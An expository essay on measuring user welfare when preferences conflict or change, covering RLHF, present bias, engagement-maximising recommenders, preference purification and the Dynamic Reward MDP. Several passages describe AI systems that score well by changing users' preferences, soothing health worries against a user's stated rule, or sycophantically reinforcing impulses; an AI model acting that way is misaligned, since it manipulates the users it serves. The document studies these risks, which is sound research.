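# Modelling user welfare when preferences conflict and change over time

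## What does it mean for a user's preferences to conflict and to change?

Recommender systems, chatbots and personal assistants act on behalf of a user, and the people who train them need to measure how well that user is doing. They usually base the measure on the user's preferences, which they learn from clicks, ratings or choices between two answers. This works less well when the user wants incompatible things at once, wants different things in different years, or comes to want new things because of the system itself. Research on the problem draws on machine learning, economics, psychology and philosophy.

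*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier preference by refusing or her later one by ordering the food.

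Now suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turned out to satisfy her more than encouraging good habits. The assistant would ignore her first request and support her routine unhealthy eating. Alice would really be content in the end, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made the rule.

### Preferences, rewards and policies

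A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time. Economists often require these rankings to be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and complete (between any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent). Given these and some further conditions, a utility function can represent the rankings by giving A a higher number than B exactly when the person prefers A. Many economists treat preferences as a summary of what people choose, while Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, take them to be states of mind that cause the choices. On the first view, Alice cannot order the burger against her own preference, because whatever she orders is what she prefers.

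Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in having one's preferences satisfied.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error towards a high score. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (for Alice's assistant, perhaps the time of day and her latest message), a set of actions (suggest a salad, place an order), probabilities for which state follows which action, and a reward function R, a rule that gives a number to each step. A policy, written π, is the system's rule for choosing actions in each state. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward:

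$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the next state, and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps that count.

In a game, R can be the score. Nobody can write down what makes an assistant's conduct good for Alice, so developers infer R from people's behaviour, ratings or comparisons. This is called reward learning, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several stages in making a chatbot, alongside training on example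 answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how choices arise from rewards. On the usual one, the Bradley–Terry or Boltzmann model, a person picks answer A over answer B with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

If A's reward is one point higher, the person picks A about 73 per cent of the time, and the model treats the remaining choices as noise.

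### Conflict at one moment and conflict across time

A person can want incompatible things at the same time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts conflicting motives into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to one's sense of identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. People also have views about their own motives, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls meta-preferences. For example, some people have racist or sexist instincts that they wish they didn't have. Preferences can also conflict within a single session on a website. In the user model of *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent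 Preferences* (2025), the deliberate side of a person decides whether to engage with a recommended item, and the impulsive side decides for how long.

Conflict across time is between the preferences of an earlier self and those of a later one. A "self" here is either a person as they are at one time or one of several motives acting at once, with its own preferences. Using the term doesn't require believing that Alice is two people.

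Conflict and change can each occur without the other. A smoker may feel the same craving and the same regret every day for thirty years. Strohmaier and Messerli describe someone who wanted to be a firefighter as a child and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. That person's preferences have changed but may never have conflicted. A system that keeps selling the smoker cigarettes serves one of two motives the smoker still has, whereas a system that keeps sending the accountant firefighting vacancies is acting on an outdated preference.

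Temptation often produces both conflicts together. A common model of it is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth its face value divided by 1 + d. A person who discounts this way prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, which is worth only 55 to her. If both sums are delayed by another 30 days, the order reverses, because 100 dollars in 30 days is worth about 3.23 and 110 dollars in 31 days about 3.44. So she plans to wait for the 110 dollars, but takes the 100 when day 30 arrives. Her preference changes even though she has learned nothing new and still weighs delays in the same way.

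Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee such reversals in themselves from people who do not. In their example, a naive walker sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated walker with similar tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Alice's instruction to refuse her own future requests looks much like taking the longer route.

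### Why preferences change

Whether it really is one depends on why she later asks for fast food, and the request alone does not settle that.

Alice may have learned something, such as good news from her doctor. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine that you are indifferent between two lottery tickets until you hear that the left-hand one is the winner. They call this a change in a derived preference, because your new ranking follows from a belief and a more fundamental preference for winning, which has not changed. In another of their examples, a university applicant values admission at 20, a wasted application at −10 and not applying at 0. With a 40 per cent chance of admission, applying is worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2, so she prefers to apply. If the chance drops to 30 per cent, applying is worth −1 and she prefers not to apply, though she values admission as much as before.

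A user's preferences may also change just because she is hungry. Kanwal and Tran report that hunger and arousal reliably alter people's impatience and their attitude to risk. Satiation works the other way, so someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another. These changes tend to reverse within hours.

Drift is a slower change that nobody decides to make. People tend to like what they meet often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who attended a course covered with a bag. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. Choosing can also change preferences. After a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. According to research that Kanwal and Tran review, this happens mostly when the first preference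 was weak or uncertain. A few late orders might be enough to change Alice's preferences.

Adaptation to circumstances can look like drift from outside, but the person's options cause the change. The fox in the fable, for example, decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Similarly, if fresh food is expensive where Alice lives, she may stop wanting it. For this reason, feminist and critical race scholars cited by Kanwal and Tran refuse to take preferences about work, care or obedience at face value when people form them under structural inequality.

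People also change themselves on purpose. Franklin and colleagues mention learning and "character planning", and Alice's original rule may have been an example, if she hoped that after some months without burgers she would no longer miss them. Other changes come from experiences that the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative, which teach a person something no description could have taught and alter what they care about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw on Paul's work in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* to warn that anchoring people to their current values may prevent such experiences.

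### Changed beliefs and changed values

Suppose Alice orders the burger because she wrongly believes that the restaurant has cut the salt. Her assistant should correct this factual mistake, because she still cares about her health and would want to know. Now suppose instead that she knows how much salt the burger contains, but has come to care less about her health and more about eating what she likes. An assistant that keeps bringing up the salt is then arguing for her former preferences, since it is telling her nothing new.

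The boundary is less sharp than it looks in the example. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if it isn't justified by another preference together with the person's beliefs. They argue that fundamental preferences sometimes change, whereas on a traditional view only our information does. A designer who models beliefs separately also still has to make a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues point out that the designer must choose a scoring rule that the system cannot satisfy by deceiving the user. One such rule would score each step as the user would judge it if their beliefs were correct.

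Reward learning tends to mix the two up because it starts from behaviour, which depends on preferences, beliefs, moods and mistakes together. Carroll and colleagues accept this and define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique returns for that person in their present cognitive state, meaning everything in the person that affects their evaluations. This can give odd results. For example, a learner that assumes competent play will infer that a poor chess player is trying to lose.

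*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) isolates the effect of a false belief. A person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge reappears on the right, so she prefers a step to the left. A learning system that correctly models the edge as a dead end, and assumes that she does too, infers that she values something on the left. Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions, one for the reward of the steps she sees and one for her own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. They prove that this recovers her goal if her choices between short stretches of the robot's path match her preferences over the futures she imagines. This is an advance in handling false beliefs, but the proof assumes that she has one goal that never changes.

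People's beliefs can affect the preferences they report, even when everyone is asked the same question. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, with one clip showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third watched no video. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that had seen no video. Still, a reward model that doesn't account for beliefs would treat the different choices as a difference in how much people value caution.

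Temptation misleads a learner in much the same way. Evans and colleagues gave their inference program three episodes in which someone chose the doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. When the program allowed for temptation, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. More data alone cannot decide between these inferences, because some assumption about how people go wrong has to come from outside the data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot rule out even the absurd hypothesis that people act to minimise their own satisfaction.

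### The assumption of a single static reward function

Most methods for aligning AI systems with what people want ignore these distinctions and use a single, fixed reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find that inverse reinforcement learning (which infers the reward function from behaviour), RLHF and direct preference optimisation (which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model) all represent preferences as a reward function. They list the assumption that preferences are static among the limitations of this approach.

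The assumption is convenient because a single R gives every policy one expected total, so any two policies can be compared and "best" has a definite meaning. Developers can also pool judgements from different days and use quick comparisons, which are easy to collect. But according to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), training on judgements made during the interaction pushes systems towards immediate approval.

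Pooling has its own drawback, which follows from the choice formula. Suppose Alice firmly prefers salad every morning and a burger every night, and the recorded choices are split evenly between mornings and nights. If the reward model does not include the time of day, the best fit gives both meals the same reward, as if Alice had no preference between them.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single true reward function lies behind a person's shifting choices. If one does exist, they see two ways that better methods might find it. The learner could correct for every bias in the person's feedback, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result is an obstacle to this. Alternatively, the person could give feedback in an ideal state, fully informed and calm, but nobody attains that state.

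A more modest repair is to keep the estimate up to date. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes inferring the reward function afresh from examples of the user's current preferences. In the simulations of Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant's record of the user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values at each step. If λ is 0.1, Alice's current values get a tenth of the weight and her past values share the rest. Whoever sets λ therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, how much her past values count. In these simulations, the assistant also pulls the user's values back towards its record of them.

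So a designer who writes down one R has taken a position on which preferences count: those of the Alice who made the rule, the Alice who is hungry, or an Alice who later looks back on both. If more than one counts, the designer has to decide how to weigh preferences that she never holds at the same time. The designer also has to decide how the system may influence her preferences, since an assistant can score well by changing Alice as well as by helping her. Carroll and colleagues make these choices explicit with the Dynamic Reward MDP, an extension of the MDP that gives each cognitive state its own reward function.

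## What should a system serve when a user wants two things at once?

Alice opens a video app at eleven at night, meaning to watch one clip before bed. An hour later she is still watching and wishes she weren't. Her preferences may not have changed, because a person can want both the next clip and sleep at the same time. But developers who measure only viewing time will count the hour as evidence that the app served her well.

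### Planners, doers and present bias

Economists have studied such conflicts since at least the 1970s. Thomas Schelling's 1978 article on "egonomics", or the art of self-management, treated self-control as a strategic game between a person's present and future selves. In *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, Schrage describes a dieter with one self that buys ice cream and another that eats it at midnight. One self can sometimes restrain another in advance, for example by hiding the cigarettes. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin later divided the person into a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer. Mitrouchev and Buonomo note in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics* (2023) that economists who use such models usually let the planner decide what is good for the person.

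Another approach, like the hyperbolic discounting described earlier, keeps a single decision-maker who gives extra weight to the present. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, which David Laibson made popular in 1997, a person at time t values a stream of satisfactions u as

$$U_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \delta^k u_{t+k}$$

The factor δ represents ordinary patience and reduces the value of a satisfaction a little more with each step of delay. The factor β, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the value of all future satisfactions by the same proportion. If β is 1, the person never abandons a plan merely because its date has arrived.

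Suppose Alice's β is 0.5 and her δ is 1, and that staying up to watch videos brings her 6 units of enjoyment that night and 10 units of tiredness the next day. When she thinks about it the day before, both are in the future and so both are discounted. Staying up is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, and she plans an early night. When the evening comes, the enjoyment is immediate and only the tiredness is discounted. Staying up is now worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1, so she watches.

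### Why longer use can mean lower welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this sort of conflict can mislead a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

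In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user such as Alice sees a stream of items. Her impulsive side, "system 1", reacts first. With probability p the item appeals to it, and she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If the item doesn't appeal to system 1, her deliberate side, "system 2", decides whether she stays. The two names come from psychology, but here they are only labels for the impulsive and deliberate sides.

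System 2 gets an average value of v̄ from each item while it is interested. After each item it stays interested with probability q, and once it loses interest it gets nothing more from the session. Each item also takes up time that would be worth W to the user if she spent it on something else. System 2 takes into account that system 1 may keep her watching after she has had enough, and it opens the app only if the visit is worthwhile on average. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span".

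A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these items brings a net gain of v̄ − W. In the second phase Alice wants to leave but can do so only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases together gives her expected welfare S and the expected length T of her session:

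$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the first expression is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both S and T are zero.

Both a higher q and a higher p make sessions longer. But a higher q means that she is enjoying more of what she watches (provided that v̄ is greater than W), whereas a higher p means that she spends more time unable to stop. Suppose that W is 1, v̄ is 3 and q is 0.8, so that system 2 wants five items on average. The platform now tries out content that differs only in its moreishness:

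| Moreishness (p) | Average session, in items | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Sessions on the platform grow to three times their original length and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare. They suggest this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly announce they are deleting their accounts.

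The platform could not have detected the problem from session length alone. Sessions of nine items can come from content with p = 0.8, as in the table, which gives Alice a welfare of 6, or from content with no moreishness and a span of 8/9, which gives her 18. This does not depend on the platform's motives, since the model leaves out profit. A browser plug-in that re-ranked items on Alice's behalf would make the same mistake if it had data only on her past engagement.

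Moreishness can be good for the user, because what makes content hard to leave can also make it more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ rises with moreishness and equals 3 + p, while the other numbers stay the same. Alice's welfare then peaks at 11.5, when p is about 0.55 and she watches about six items. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.94, where she watches nearly 20 items and gains nothing.

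Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises engagement can be worse for the user than the best content available in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may have a higher span (q) but a lower value per item (v̄), like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With W at 1 and no moreishness, a video series with v̄ = 1.2 and q = 0.9 keeps Alice for ten items and gives her a welfare of 2, while a better series with v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5 keeps her for two items and gives her 4. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement does almost as well for the user as maximising her welfare directly.

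So a platform needs something other than session length to find out what kind of content it has. It could survey users after their sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, among sufficiently long sessions, average welfare falls with length if p is greater than q and rises if q is greater than p. But this test can miss a good deal of harm. In the table's second row, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, so users would report more satisfaction after longer sessions, even though they would be better off with less moreish content.

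The platform could also count how many people open the app. If sessions get longer but fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. Break reminders are informative too, because a reminder has little appeal to system 1 and so returns the decision to system 2. If many users leave as soon as they see one, they probably already wanted to leave. Autoplay takes that decision away from system 2. If switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is likely to be more moreish.

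A longer menu of recommendations gives system 2 better options, but it also makes it more likely that something on the menu appeals to system 1. If each thumbnail has an independent 20 per cent chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A platform that sets menu length to maximise engagement will therefore tend to make the menu too long, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which it makes the menu too short.

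These results come from a simple model in which users can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them, items don't depend on what came before, and nobody forms a habit. Habit would probably make matters worse, since a platform could then raise p by changing the user as well as the content.

### Can the deliberate side steer the algorithm?

If the platform won't solve the problem, Alice might try to solve it herself by refusing the recommendations she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* analyses when this would work. As in the model above, she has two systems, but here system 2 controls whether she accepts a recommendation and system 1 controls how long she stays with it.

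In one of the paper's examples, Alice uses a music service while working. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Calm music is better for her, but the singer keeps her listening for longer. Other users are not working, and for them the singer is both better and more engaging. The algorithm is designed to maximise listening. It has to estimate which kind of listener Alice is, and it updates that estimate each time she accepts or refuses a recommendation.

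The paper treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Each kind of user first commits to how often they will accept each kind of item. The algorithm has enough data to determine these strategies, and it responds with the recommendations that best meet its objective.

Suppose that Alice listens to 10 songs on average when she accepts the singer and 4 when she accepts calm music. If she always accepts, the algorithm won't gain by offering her calm music. If she accepts the singer only a fraction f of the time, recommending the singer yields 10f songs on average, while recommending calm music yields 4. She therefore has to accept the singer less than 40 per cent of the time for calm music to be the better recommendation.

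Whether this is enough depends on the other listeners. Let λ be the share of listeners who are like Alice, and let m be a weighted measure of the extra listening the algorithm gets from everyone else by recommending the singer. If 4λ is at least m, people like Alice can get calm music from the first recommendation without ever having to refuse the singer, because the algorithm accounts for how often they would refuse anything but calm music.

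If people like Alice are rarer than that, the algorithm opens with the singer. She then has to refuse and go without music for a while to show what kind of listener she is. Let the singer be worth 8 to her and calm music 10, and let γ be the weight she gives to the next recommendation relative to the present one. Accepting the singer every time is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting calm music from then on is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is greater than 0.8. The paper expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations ahead that she takes into account. For rewards $r_{\text{calm}}$ and $r_{\text{singer}}$, she refuses only if

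$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_{\text{calm}}}{r_{\text{calm}} - r_{\text{singer}}}$$

In this example the horizon has to be longer than 5 recommendations. If the singer were worth 9.5 to Alice, it would have to be longer than 20. The required horizon is therefore longest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. Alice then loses little each time she gives in, but if her horizon is too short she gives in every time and the losses add up. With a long enough horizon she loses only a fixed amount at the start.

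The paper then adds a button that lets her show disinterest at a small cost c, such as an extra click. The fraction on the right becomes

$$\frac{r_{\text{calm}} - \left(\frac{4}{10}\, r_{\text{singer}} - c\right)}{r_{\text{calm}} - r_{\text{singer}}}$$

With the singer worth 8 again and c at 0.2, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. Alice can press the button and still accept the singer a little under 40 per cent of the time, whereas without the button she can communicate her preference only by giving up music. The button helps less when the tempting item is far more engaging than the good one, because she then has to refuse the tempting item almost every time even with the button.

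The same reasoning applies to chatbots. The paper describes a therapy chatbot that can keep conversations going by offering emotional validation, even when this delays the patient's progress. A patient who wanted to be challenged would have to turn down comfort early on to get something better in later weeks, which people who need therapy may find especially hard. The paper's model may also understate the burden on ordinary users, since it assumes they know exactly how good each option is for them and the algorithm has perfect information about their strategies.

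### Is the deliberate self the real one?

Both models measure Alice's welfare by what system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, and system 1's as an obstacle to satisfying them. This choice affects their results. In the table, the session of nine items is worse for Alice than the session of five because each of the four extra items reduces her welfare by 1 and gives system 2 nothing. If system 1's pleasure also counted, and was worth more than 1 per item, the longer session would be better.

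Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who doubts that the planner always deserves priority. Something the doer does may be one of the best experiences of a person's life, even if she would have decided against it beforehand and regrets it afterwards. They also report the economist Douglas Bernheim's complaint that terms such as "present bias" contain a value judgement. An economist who says Alice made a mistake by staying up, because her β is below 1, has already assumed that her welfare is what she would calculate with a β of 1.

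Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the whole method of preference purification. Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive ability, full attention and perfect self-control, and then treat those choices as their real preferences. Infante and colleagues argue that this method models a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no psychological theory gives us reason to believe the inner agent exists.

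In some experiments, people's choices depend on something that seems irrelevant. In one, some students received a coffee mug and stated the price at which they would sell it, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median valuation was 7.12 dollars among the sellers and 3.12 among the choosers. In another, workers picked a snack for the following week, and they picked unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than after lunch. These choices are inconsistent, but it is hard to say which price or which snack was the mistake.

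Infante and colleagues argue against treating system 2 as the inner agent that purification needs. They say that the automatic processes of system 1 evolved first, and that conscious reasoning may serve mainly to support them. System 2 could then be good at solving particular problems without having a complete and consistent ranking of everything a person might choose.

They also use a thought experiment in which an ordinary man called Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of the cream cake and the fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but also has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would help his health. If these facts don't settle which option is better overall, he makes no reasoning error by following his inclination to take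 whichever is more prominent. Removing all of Joe's reasoning errors therefore doesn't have to reveal a hidden preference for fruit.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for exactly the same electricity. They also allow that two-system models may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. Someone who deletes an app every month and always reinstalls it seems to resemble those drug users, but it is less clear that someone who watches three clips instead of two does.

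The philosopher Daniel Hausman has replied that we can often identify what matters most to a person without imagining an inner agent. Joe's general concern for his health and deep regret about his sugar binges are good evidence that he would rather have the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, respond that Joe's regrets depend on his situation too. He regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which regret reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

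This response works best when Joe sometimes regrets the cake and sometimes regrets the fruit. If he regretted the cake in nearly every situation, including soon after eating it, and hardly ever regretted the fruit, Hausman's evidence would be strong. A platform could look for this asymmetry by asking users about the same session at several times.

*The econ within or the econ above* offers a different defence of purification, based on a distinction between two notions of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how someone arrives at a preference, and seems to require an inner agent who reasons correctly. Structural rationality concerns only whether a person's attitudes fit together, so it rules out, for example, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. On this account, purified preferences are those a person would have if their attitudes were coherent, and no inner agent has to produce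 them. But there is usually more than one way to become coherent. Joe could always prefer the fruit or always prefer the cake, so coherence alone doesn't determine which preference is the purified one.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest interpretation, which they call regularisation. An economist who models unemployment by location has to assign one home to each job seeker, including those who have two homes or none. The assignment makes the data usable, but nobody believes it shows where these people truly live. A designer could likewise treat system 2 as a simplification chosen for a purpose.

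Most of Kleinberg and colleagues' argument still holds if both of Alice's systems count. Content of very different worth to her can still produce nine-item sessions, so session length remains a poor measure of her welfare. But the claim that she is worse off whenever moreishness rises and nothing else changes depends on leaving out system 1's enjoyment. The designer can't determine whether to leave it out by observing her behaviour more closely.

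### Helping people reach a considered judgement

Rather than deciding in advance which side of Alice is right, a system could help her think the matter through and then act on her conclusion. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose this as a goal for behavioural economics. They borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls and use it for the choice a person would make after carefully considering all the information they could feasibly have had at the time. (Informed-preference theories of welfare appeal to a similar idea.)

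They write D(X) for the decision a person actually makes, where X covers that person's preferences and circumstances, and D\*(X) for the decision they would make in reflective equilibrium. The error is the difference:

$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X)$$

Those who would leave people entirely to their own choices assume this error is close to zero. Those who nudge people, for example by enrolling all employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, assume everyone errs in the same direction. Ordinary recommender systems offer people what similar people have chosen, which assumes the errors average out, but they don't if Alice and people like her stay up too late every night. Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms that reduce each person's error, whichever direction it takes.

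Their model for this is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which a financial consultant discussed retirement saving with employees, who could commit part of their future pay rises to it. Of 315 employees approached, 286 wanted the advice. Among those who met the consultant, 28 per cent increased their saving at once, 56 per cent chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16 per cent chose no increase. A single default would have treated them all alike. The figures show that people wanted help and used it to reach different decisions, but not that each of them chose well.

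Ludwig and colleagues think that algorithms could give such help more cheaply and more often. A language model can rewrite a credit card offer so that the late fees are easy to find, and a predictive model can estimate someone's risk of losing their job. An assistant can also point out a common error, such as continuing with a project only because of the money already spent on it. Ludwig and colleagues care whether the choice matches the person's considered judgement, so the person need not do all the reflecting. If Alice opens the video app at eleven o'clock, it might show a message that she usually stays for an hour when she opens it this late, and ask when she would like to stop.

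It is hard to tell whether such help has worked. Ludwig and colleagues suggest an imperfect test: present the decision to a small random sample of users in new ways and with new arguments. If their choices don't change, they may be in reflective equilibrium. This test has trouble with SuperReasoner, who has already considered everything but still changes his choice when someone moves the cake. There may be no equilibrium for an algorithm to help him reach. A stable choice isn't always a considered one either, since a heavy smoker may reach for a cigarette however anyone frames the decision.

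Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, supports the proposal but doubts that reflection at one moment is enough. Someone may think carefully, make a choice that passes every test at the time, and find at seventy that it was a poor one. The assistant can also distort the user's reflection, because language models tend to be sycophantic, reinforcing whatever the user has just said. If Alice tells her assistant at midnight that she deserves another episode, a sycophantic assistant will help her justify it. Nagaraj suggests safeguards such as dissenting explanations and displays of uncertainty. He also warns that people value decisions more, and regret them less, when the decisions feel like their own.

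Nagaraj tried the idea in a small simulation in which AI agents chose between a practical car and a luxury one. He gave one agent a reflective preference for the practical car but a bias towards the luxury one. General advice in favour of practicality didn't overcome the bias, but prompting the agent to reflect on its own values after it had picked the luxury car did. This is weak evidence about people, because Nagaraj specified the agent's reflective preference himself, whereas a designer doesn't know a real user's.

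Schrage proposes that users write down their considered judgements in advance, in a charter for their AI agent. In his example, a finance chief tells an agent to flag any supplier contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5 per cent, and then at 11 p.m. orders it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and brings it to her attention, without obeying or refusing. Schrage says the charter has authority because she wrote it after reflection and away from temptation, and he doesn't claim that her daytime self is superior. But those conditions still favour the planner, just as they would favour Joe at the mirror over Joe in the cafeteria. Recording the conflict also doesn't always leave the decision open, because if the contract expires at midnight, waiting for her to reconsider has the same effect as refusing.

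## How can changing preferences be written into a reinforcement-learning model?

In the models of the video app and the music service, the user's tastes are fixed, so the platform can exploit the tastes of Alice's impulsive side but can't change them. An ordinary MDP has the same limitation, because its reward function R stays the same whatever the system does. In a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), the system's actions can change how the person evaluates things.

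### The parts of the model

Carroll and colleagues define a DR-MDP as a set of five components:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

S is the set of states of the world outside the person, and A is the set of actions, as in an ordinary MDP. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, and θ is any one of them. For example, Alice has one θ when she is determined to eat well and a different θ after she has stopped worrying about her health.

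The transition function T gives the probability of the next outside state and the next cognitive state together:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

An action can therefore change the world, the person or both. If the assistant tells Alice that her blood pressure is nothing to worry about, the contents of her fridge stay the same, but her θ may change.

Finally, each cognitive state θ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so a single step can have several rewards. A step can be evaluated using the reward function of a state Alice is not in when the step happens. For example, determined Alice's reward function applies to the burger she will order three years from now, even if she is no longer determined by then.

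The definition leaves open what belongs in θ and what belongs in s. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function has changed because she has just eaten. A designer can avoid this by recording the meal in s and leaving θ unchanged, but only for things the designer has thought of and can measure. If tiredness affects Alice's ratings and the model doesn't record it, its effect will look like a change in her reward function.

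### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example concerns Bob, who has two possible cognitive states, "natural" and "influenced". At each step, a system can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is in his natural state at the next step. The outside state never changes. The two reward functions are:

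| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Each row applies at every step, whatever state Bob is in. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them, while influenced Bob wants it to always show them, even if he later stops believing them.

Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy π can expect when $R_\theta$ scores every step. The policy is optimal with respect to the cognitive state θ if no other policy π′ can expect more:

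$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'$$

Suppose the interaction lasts H steps and the system shows Bob conspiracy theories in k of them. Natural Bob's total reward is 10(H − k) − 100k, or 10H − 110k, which is highest when k is 0. Influenced Bob's total reward is 100k − 100(H − k), or 200k − 100H, which is highest when k equals H. Over ten steps, a system that never shows the theories scores 100 with natural Bob and −1,000 with influenced Bob. A system that always shows them scores −1,000 with natural Bob and 1,000 with influenced Bob. Showing them in half the steps is optimal for neither, scoring −450 with natural Bob and 0 with influenced Bob.

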